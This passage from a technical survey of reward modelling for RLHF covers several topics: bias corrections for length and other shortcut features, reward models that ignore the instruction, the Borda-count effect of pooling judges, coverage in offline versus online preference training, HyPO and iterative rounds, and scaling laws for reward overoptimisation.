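Here $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting $K$ means a pair matched for length and tone needs a wider score gap to reach the same loss, so training gives more weight to pairs where shortcuts can't help. The last term penalises $\rho_j$, the correlation within a batch between the scores and shortcut $j$.

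The settings suggest that the correlation penalty accounts for most of the effect. Ye and colleagues keep both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at or below 0.1. With a gap of 1, the $K$ term raises the push on a matched pair only from 0.27 to 0.29. But a score perfectly correlated with length would incur a penalty of 0.1 at the peak setting and 0.06 at the end of training, both larger than the 0.05 by which the word-counting rule in the opening example lowers the loss.

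On RewardBench, the corrected model scored 87.8, against 84.7 for an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHFlow mixture and 87.0 for the best rival correction. On RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, its scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. Yet it was right on only 46.9% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, while one competitor reached 53.0%. Its result was worse than guessing, so some bias toward the worse response remained.

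The method corrects only for features that someone thought to measure, a limitation that *DynaCF* (2026) finds in many corrections. It can also remove the influence of qualities that judges may reasonably value. Ye and colleagues' list of shortcut features, for example, includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. Even length is sometimes worth rewarding, because a complete answer needs more words than a partial one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore aims only to stop extra words from raising the score when correctness stays the same.

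Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a penalty for length from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they ran the same training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded. Showing this would require measuring several features in the responses the policy writes after the correction. Near-zero correlations on a benchmark's responses, like those that Ye and colleagues report, are not enough.

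### When the score ignores the instruction

The loss doesn't force a reward model to use the instruction, because most responses appear in the data with only one instruction. Suppose someone asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a six-year-old, and the judge prefers a simple answer to a technical one. The reward model can fit this label by scoring the simple answer higher whatever the request. If the data doesn't also compare these two answers for a biology lecturer's question, nothing in training shows that the technical one should score higher there.

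Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether a public reward model's scores depend on the instruction by replacing the instructions in its training data with others from the same data. The gaps between chosen and rejected scores stayed centred on their original values. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question from a worked solution changed the score relatively little. Neither test proves that the model is wrong. A solution often makes the question obvious, and if two responses are irrelevant to a random instruction, the better written one may still deserve the higher score.

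*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, stricter test that pairs similar instructions that have different right answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. A consistent reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" for the RAM question. It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher for the RAM question than for the ROM question.

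| | Picks the right response | Picks the right instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward model trained on one dataset | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Reward model trained on all four datasets | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

Three of the researchers judged only 100 examples to produce the human figures, but the difference is too large for this to matter much. Much of the failure comes from ordinary preference pairs. Both responses usually address the instruction, so the reward model rarely has to check whether a response is about RAM. Pooling four datasets that share this weakness didn't fix it. Replacing words with synonyms during training and averaging scores with those of similar training examples raised the two figures only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

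Pairs that can be ranked only by reading the instruction address the cause more directly. Singhal and colleagues made some by taking the *rejected* response to an instruction and marking it as better than the chosen response to a different instruction. This was their only change to the data that lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The off-topic responses that Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade team marked as rejected serve a similar purpose.

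### Separating the two parts of a reward

Mao and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a reward depends on the response alone. They split the score into a prompt-related part $r_1$ and a prompt-free part $r_2$:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y).$$

For two responses, the prompt-free gap $g$ is the amount to subtract so that, averaged over the instructions that might have produced them, the rest of the score favours neither:

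$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - g\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose two instructions are equally likely to have produced the answers about photosynthesis. If the simple answer scores 3 higher for the child and 1 lower for the lecturer, $g$ is 1, and the instruction moves the gap 2 above or below that. If it scores 3.0 higher for the child and 2.8 higher for the lecturer, $g$ is 2.9, and the instruction moves the gap by only 0.1.

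The left side of the equation falls steadily as $g$ rises, so we can find $g$ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, without a second reward model. The average runs over instructions sampled from the dataset, each weighted by how likely it is to have led to these two responses, so a request for a pancake recipe gets almost no weight here. The weighting is fragile for long responses because the original instruction can be so much likelier than the others that it takes nearly all the weight, and then almost the entire gap counts as prompt-free.

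During training, Mao and colleagues compute $g$ for each pair in a batch, with the chosen response first, and update the model only on pairs where $g$ is low. The other pairs go back into the pool and may be drawn again. A large positive $g$ means that the model already scores the chosen response higher for reasons unrelated to the instruction, so training on the pair would strengthen this bias. A negative $g$ means that the label contradicts the bias, which makes the pair especially useful.

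To test this, they built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. Selecting pairs by $g$ raised a small reward model's RewardBench average from 50.6 to 55.8. In another test, they copied half the pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, and reversed the label to match. Ordinary training on this mixture lowered the average from 52.0 to 46.4, because the model followed the reversed preferences even when the prompt didn't include the length request. Training with the selection method gave an average of 51.6.

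On 300,000 pairs from the RLHFlow mixture, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 72 to 82. The gain looks larger than Ye and colleagues', but it started from a much lower score. The ordinary RLHFlow model of the same size used for comparison had already reached 84.7, so some of the 10 points may only make up for a weak baseline. The policy results are better evidence, since the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 44.7% when reward models trained on the SHP dataset picked the best of 32 responses.

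Clear and accurate writing is better for almost any request, so a prompt-free reward isn't always a fault. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward may not split into a simple sum, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself.

### Pooling people who disagree

The reward model has access to the instruction, but usually not to who made each judgement or by what standard. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the voting method in Zhao and colleagues' example.

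Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of judges who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and suppose the data compares every pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda count, up to a constant, and the right side increases with the response's score. So the response with the highest average win rate against all its rivals gets the highest score.

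The winner under this rule can lose to another response in a direct vote. For example, five judges might rank three replies to someone who asks for feedback on a short story. Two rank them gentle, vague, blunt, and three rank them blunt, gentle, vague. If first place earns two points and second place one, the gentle reply wins with seven points to the blunt reply's six, even though three of the five judges prefer the blunt reply. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same pattern with colours.

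| Reply | From two judges | From three judges | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gentle | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blunt | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Vague | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Three of the five judges prefer the blunt reply to the gentle one, and the same three rank it first overall. But solving the equations gives the gentle reply a score 0.31 higher, which corresponds to 58% of judges preferring it to the blunt one.

The vague reply causes this reversal although nobody ranks it first. Without it, the data would compare only the gentle and blunt replies, and the blunt reply would win 60% of the comparisons. A developer who chooses which responses to compare can therefore change the result without changing anyone's opinion. Judges can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three who like blunt feedback falsely ranked the vague reply above the gentle one, the blunt reply would win by 6 points to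 5.

A majority can also outvote people with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score answers that include it lower. Unlike in the case of the blunt reply, the majority gets its way here, but users are worse off on average. Which result is worse depends on whether the aim is to follow votes or to maximise benefit.

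Pooling does less harm when disagreement affects all responses alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual differences are independent and have the same distribution for every response.

They also studied the hidden context in HH-RLHF's separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels by testing reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Jailbreaks are designed to blur the distinction that Bai and colleagues' combined reward model had learned.

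To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. In another version, scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the failure rate on jailbreaks to 13.4%, though accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower than the ordinary combined model's. Scoring this way favours responses that look acceptable under both standards. It would be a poor way to choose between gentle and blunt feedback, where neither the people who prefer gentle feedback nor those who prefer blunt feedback are wrong.

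Other rules for combining votes are possible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make it match majority preferences. But majorities can form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking can agree with all three.

### What more of the same data leaves unchanged

Collecting more pairs in the same proportions reduces the effect of random labelling errors and helps the reward model recognise quality more reliably. But in the word-counting example, going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 would leave the best weight on length at 0.62, because the pairs that would lower it would still make up the same share of the data. Only the standard error would change, falling from 0.07 to 0.007.

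A million more pairs also won't correct a reward model that ignores the instruction if the response alone is enough to predict nearly every label. When judges are pooled, more votes make the Borda count more precise, but the gentle reply still wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, as Zhao and colleagues later did in another setting, that even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average value. A developer would need a different kind of data, such as ratings of how much the choice matters or a record of who made each judgement.

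## Training on a fixed set of comparisons or on fresh ones

As training changes the policy, it may begin to produce responses unlike any in the preference data. Developers can leave the data as it is, as standard DPO does, or have the policy generate new responses during training and score them with the existing reward model, as PPO does. They can also collect new judgements of those responses. Researchers call the first approach offline and the other two online, but usage varies. Some papers count PPO with a fixed reward model as online because the responses are new, while others count it as offline because the judgements are old.

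### The coverage coefficient

For one instruction $x$, let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the process that supplied the data. The coverage coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between its probability of a response and the data's:

$$C(\pi) = \max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

This coefficient limits how much larger a reward model's average squared error can be on the policy's responses than on the data. If the coefficient is 10 and the error on the data is 0.01, the error on the policy's responses is at most 0.1. If the policy writes a response that could never have appeared in the data, the coefficient is infinite and sets no limit.

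Global coverage requires one finite limit that holds for every policy training could produce, even one that always writes the same very rare response. Partial coverage requires a limit only for some policies, such as those within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Useful global coverage is out of reach for open-ended text. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and a policy that always wrote it would have a coefficient above $10^{30}$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also calls such coverage extremely hard to achieve, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially.

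### Three pancake recipes

Suppose a model can answer a request for a pancake recipe in three ways, but the data compares only two of them, a clear recipe and a muddled one. The table gives the probability of each answer under the reference model and two possible policies, P and Q.

| | Clear | Muddled | No flour | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 |
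| Policy P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Policy Q | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.73 |

The DPO loss depends only on how far each policy has changed the odds of the clear recipe over the muddled one. Both policies make these odds 3 to 1:

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.49} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.49} = \log\frac{0.3}{0.49} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.49} = \log 3.$$

P and Q therefore have the same loss at any $\beta$. If 75% of judges prefer the clear recipe and $\beta = 1$, both have the lowest possible loss, even though Q leaves out the flour 60% of the time. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO can use responses from any model, but that lowering its loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

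The KL divergences do tell the policies apart:

$$\begin{aligned}
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) &= 0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.49} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.49} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.02} \approx 0.40,\\
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) &= 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.49} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.49} + 0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.02} \approx 1.73.
\end{aligned}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the KL penalty is 1.33 larger for Q than for P. To estimate the penalty, a developer samples from each policy and averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Q often produces the recipe without flour, and each such sample adds $\log 30$, or 3.4, to the sum. Averaging over the two recipes in the data instead would give −0.35 for P and −1.04 for Q, which would wrongly favour Q.

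Among all policies with odds of 3 to 1, the one closest to the reference model leaves out the flour only 2.3% of the time. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a recipe is good, so it would hold back an excellent one just as strongly if the reference model rarely wrote it, and only a new comparison could correct that.

### What DPO and online RLHF need

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. This is a different team from the Song and colleagues who compared numbers of instructions and responses. The paper uses "online RLHF" to mean methods such as PPO with a fixed reward model.

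Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward minus its KL penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it. Suppose that the data's responses come from the reference model, and that the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on them. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

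where $O$ hides a constant factor. $C_{\text{partial}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$ and can be much smaller.

DPO also needs global coverage. Without it, some policy fits the data to within $\varepsilon$ but has a $J$ of minus infinity. For example, suppose the reference model writes the clear recipe half the time and the muddled one the other half, and never leaves out the flour. Suppose also that a policy's implied rewards for these two recipes are both 0.01 too low, a squared error of 0.0001. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the remaining 9.5% or so goes to the recipe without flour. The reference model gives that recipe zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

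A real language model gives every text some probability, so its divergence would be large but finite. The proof shows that such a policy fits the data, but not that DPO training will find it.

Online RLHF avoids the problem if the reward model's scores are bounded. Suppose they all lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the best policy must gain at least as much in score as it pays in penalty. It can gain at most $2R$, and therefore

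$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The policy stays within this distance of the reference model, so the data only needs to cover policies within the same distance. Developers can enforce the bound by clipping or normalising the scores, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

The bound gives little protection when $\beta$ is low. In the original example, suppose the reward model gives the clear recipe 0.55 and the muddled one −0.55, but mistakenly gives the one without flour the maximum of 1. The best policy then produces the recipe without flour 4.6% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but 79% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{partial}}$ can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

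Leaving responses out of the comparison data does less harm when they share features with the responses included. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues compared only 50. Both DPO and online RL still raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50. When responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen ones regardless of quality. The model that learned to write 81 headings generalised in a similar way.

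### Adding a penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing penalty to DPO. Each training step computes the usual DPO loss on fixed pairs. The policy also generates new responses, which are used only to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. The method needs no new judgements and no reward model.

They tested it on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used and on general chat with Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

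| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries, 1.4-billion-parameter model: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| The same model: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter model: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| The same model: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench, conversations of two turns | 7.75 | 8.09 |

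Llama had scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before this training, so DPO lowered its score and HyPO did not. The reductions in divergence are clear, but the smaller summarisation model's higher win rate is less certain because results varied by about 2.4 points between runs. HyPO also remained below published PPO results on summarisation, so the penalty explains only part of online RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better than DPO's implied reward.

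Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an implicit reward model and a separate reward model on the same preferences. Each was more accurate about half the time on new pairs from the same dataset, but the separate model was more accurate in 95% of the experiments on pairs from other datasets.

They then gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model two rounds of DPO on new responses. Ordinary DPO had already raised its AlpacaEval score from 5.9 to 10.1. The further rounds raised it to 13.9 when a separate reward model ranked the responses, but only to 11.1 when DPO's implied reward ranked them. New responses therefore helped much more when they were ranked more accurately. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) also identifies the separate preference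 model as a key reason why repeated rounds beat offline DPO, and proposes using that model's predictions to train on fixed data.

### When a reward model meets the policy's own responses

A separate reward model can still judge the policy's responses badly. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *It Takes Two*. They trained ten reward models and ten policies from Llama 2 7B on Stack Exchange data and ran RLHF with every pairing. Improving the reward model or the starting policy helped up to a point, then brought no further gain.

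To find out why, Lu and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 instructions from two policies, then had human annotators and the best reward model choose between each pair. Their choices differed in 35% of cases according to the paper's abstract, or about 40% according to its main text. Yet the same reward model could tell good responses from worse ones in the dataset. The policies had not yet been through RLHF, so their responses were hard for the reward model to judge even before any optimisation against its scores.

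Human judges in the early projects disagreed with one another about as often, so some of the 35% is probably not due to mistakes by the reward model. The figure also comes from old models and is not an estimate for current systems.

Removing the instructions that produced mismatches gave a better policy. To automate this, Lu and colleagues looked for responses to each instruction that the reward model was likely to score wrongly. They weighted the size of each error by the policy's probability of writing that response, since an error on a response the policy never writes does no harm. Filtering instructions this way improved RLHF results by 4.5%. But it also means the policy isn't trained on the discarded instructions, whereas new comparisons could be used to train the reward model to score responses to them correctly.

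### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Iterative preference learning supplies those comparisons. Xiong and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Train a reward model on all the comparisons so far, and use it to find the best current policy.
2. Take new instructions and sample one response from this policy and one from a second policy.
3. Have judges compare the responses, add the results to the data and start again.

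They recommend choosing the second policy based on the existing data. If the original dataset covers both the reference model and the best policy well, the reference model can write the second response. Otherwise, the second policy should produce responses on which the reward model is most uncertain relative to the main policy. It should differ from the main policy only as much as the expected information justifies.

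Xiong and colleagues prove that with this kind of exploration, the method needs no coverage from the original dataset. If the reward depends linearly on $d$ features, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors) are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. This number depends on the complexity of the reward, which may be much simpler than the language model.

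Nobody knows how to calculate this uncertainty exactly for a large network, so developers use rougher methods. Anthropic compared versions of its model from different stages of training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Developers can also use the reward model to pick the best of $n$ responses from the main policy. This keeps the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the main one below $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight responses.

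In their main experiments, Xiong and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Offline training used about 77,000 comparisons. The iterative version started with 25,000 and could add 52,000 new ones, for the same total. They report that their iterative methods clearly beat ordinary DPO. Bai and colleagues found similar evidence with human judges in an experiment that compared two datasets of equal size.

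### How coverage can improve from round to round

Collecting new responses also helps without added exploration. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next responses are better examples of the choices the best policy must make. Comparisons of those responses are therefore more informative than the previous batch.

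A simplified version of their proof shows the effect. Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the policy's parameters and the best ones after round $k$. If coverage worsens with distance as quickly as their crudest bound allows, then

$$r_{k+1} = a\,e^{r_k},$$

where $a$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $n$ is the number of comparisons per round. Starting from a distance of 3 with $a = 0.1$, the limit falls to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12 in four rounds. Reaching 0.12 in one step from the original policy's responses would take about 265 times as many comparisons as one round, instead of four times as many. But with a quarter of the comparisons per round, $a$ doubles to 0.2 and the limit rises from 3 to 4.0 in the first round. The guarantee holds only if each batch is large enough.

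In their full result, let $C$ be the worst coverage at the starting distance $R$. (They measure coverage over features of responses.) To bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the best ones, the number of comparisons must grow at these rates, leaving out logarithmic factors in the batch size:

| Source of the comparisons | Number needed |
|---|---:|
| Only the original policy | at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ |
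| The current policy in each round | the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ |

If $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expressions give 100,000 and about 3,900. Neither is a realistic estimate of the number of labels needed, because the proof's constants are large. The advantage shrinks when a developer can accept a larger error.

The result requires the judges to follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy to belong to the family being trained, and the relevant features to vary in that policy's responses. It also assumes that the reward is bounded and that coverage grows fairly regularly with distance. If the judge's preferences differ from users', the policy will converge on the judge's. The lower limit for the original policy is a worst case, so many fixed datasets will do better.

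Kim and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with a reward model as the judge. DPO trained on new responses each round kept improving over five rounds. DPO trained for five passes over the first round's data soon levelled off and then got worse. Both runs trained for the same amount, but the first used five times as many comparisons, so the test does not show which method makes better use of each label.

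The general chat experiments started from Llama 3 8B. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and results on two other benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Fixed data, three passes | 41.3 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| New responses, after one round | 39.8 | 63.5 | 53.6 |
| New responses, after three rounds | 45.4 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

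Training on fixed data produced more than two thirds of the AlpacaEval gain and gave better results on the other two tests. New responses may therefore help most with conversational quality, which is also closest to what the reward model measures.

### What fresh comparisons cost

Labelling is the most obvious cost of collecting fresh comparisons. Meta began Llama 2's RLHF with 1.5 million open-source pairs and added about 1.4 million new ones. At a dollar per comparison, the new pairs would cost about $1.4 million. Labellers must also finish one batch before the model can be trained on it and generate responses for the next. Anthropic and Meta typically worked in weekly rounds. That pace would be hard to keep up for specialist subjects where labellers need weeks of notice.

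A language model can judge new responses within minutes, but repeated training on one judge's preferences strengthens its biases. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting larger batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy needs precise corrections. They also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set designed to vary every relevant feature. In theory, this method would not depend on initial coverage and would need only two rounds, but finding the ideal set requires a separate calculation for every instruction.

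The policy can also become too narrow to produce useful comparisons. Suppose it writes an excellent but unusual response 2% of the time. About 4% of the pairs of samples that judges compare will include that response. If earlier training has reduced that rate to 0.1%, only about 0.2% will. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, concludes that online preference training cannot solve this problem alone, because it still depends on what the model generates. One remedy is to reward exploration. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) does this with an extra term that encourages responses outside the existing data.

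Repeated rounds narrow the policy faster if each one measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy. With a score gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the odds favoring the better response are 2.7 to 1 after one round and 148 to 1 after five, the same as after a single round with $\beta = 0.2$. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, which works this way, and its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that corrected for the earlier rounds was still improving at the end. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by always measuring the penalty from the original reference model.

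### When a fixed set is enough

A fixed set of comparisons works best when the policy will stay close to the models that supplied the responses. For example, a developer might use a reward model only to pick the best of eight responses from the model that supplied the data. This makes any response at most eight times as likely, so the coverage coefficient is at most 8. A strong KL penalty or a short training run also limits how far the policy moves. Developers who want a much larger improvement are more likely to need new comparisons.

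Geng and colleagues showed, using fixed responses from two small Qwen models, that the responses do not all have to come from the policy. As a compromise for developers who cannot run repeated rounds, Pan and colleagues recommend having the model generate one batch of responses before DPO begins and mixing them with responses from other models.

Fixed data is also attractive when each response takes a lot of resources to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that research questions over many steps, so online reinforcement learning would require many long attempts. The supervised model attempted each task several times, and *OffSeeker* paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst. Removing pairs with tied scores left about 21,000 for DPO. All the attempts came from the model that DPO would train, so the data matched the policy well at the start of training.

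A developer can check whether the reward model still predicts people's preferences by having people compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's latest responses. If the reward model agrees with them about as often as it does on held-out pairs from the original data, another full round of labelling is unlikely to be worth its cost. If agreement has fallen, the next batch should include responses like those in the pairs where the reward model and people disagree.

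## How far to optimise against the reward

A reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. Underestimates do limited damage, because the policy just writes those responses less often. Overestimates matter more, because training raises the probability of every response that scores well. The policy therefore comes to favour overrated responses, even if the reward model's errors average out to zero.

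### Why the overestimates lie where comparisons are few

Suppose sixteen responses to a request are equally good. Judges compare eight of them with a baseline response 1,000 times each, and the other eight ten times each. The standard error of a score is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.06 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.63 after ten. The largest of eight random errors is on average 1.42 standard errors above zero, so the highest score is about 0.9 too high among the rarely compared responses and 0.09 too high among the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score that is 0.9 too high makes a response about 8,000 times more likely relative to an equally good one with an accurate score.

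*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an extreme example. One response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of the good response with one of the bad ones, but only one comparison with the other. That single label has a 27% chance of favouring the bad response. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the bad response's score rises, so the best-fitting score is infinite, and a policy with no KL penalty will always choose that response. Real reward models don't go this far, because they share parameters across responses and developers usually train them for only one pass. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions during training, so that a rarely compared pair has little effect.

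### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Researchers had often seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation, but measuring the decline carefully would have taken too many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

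They optimised in two ways, with PPO and by having the proxy pick the best of $n$ responses (best-of-$n$ sampling). With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

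For best-of-16, the KL divergence is

$$\log 16 - \tfrac{15}{16} = 2.773 - 0.938 \approx 1.84,$$

so $d$ is about 1.35. This is strictly an upper limit, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is nearly exact for long responses, where the same text is unlikely to come up twice. The table shows the gain for $a = 1$ and two invented values of $b$.

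| $n$ | KL divergence | Gain if $b = 0.25$ | Gain if $b = 0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

With $b = 0.25$, best-of-16 gets 90% of the highest possible gain. With $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at about $n = 6$, and choosing the best of 1,000 responses is worse than taking one at random.

The best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = a/2b$. Stopping at half that distance still gives 75% of the peak gain, whereas going to twice the distance loses all of it. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where half the distance gives 85% of the peak gain and twice the distance gives 61%. A developer who isn't sure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. Distances from one method don't apply to the other, because PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar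 gain. A KL limit of 1.84 taken from best-of-16 would stop PPO much too soon.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting responses by that score would still improve quality, but by less than the score rises. If quality and noise had equal variance, half of each rise in score would be a rise in quality. This kind of error lowers $a$ but can't make quality fall. They think quality falls, and so most of $b$ arises, because the proxy's score no longer tracks the gold score on responses unlike those in the training data. Poor response coverage should therefore make $b$ larger.

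Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more data generally gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

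### How the peak grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others. The most that training can do is find the best of those $2M$. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is at most

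$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

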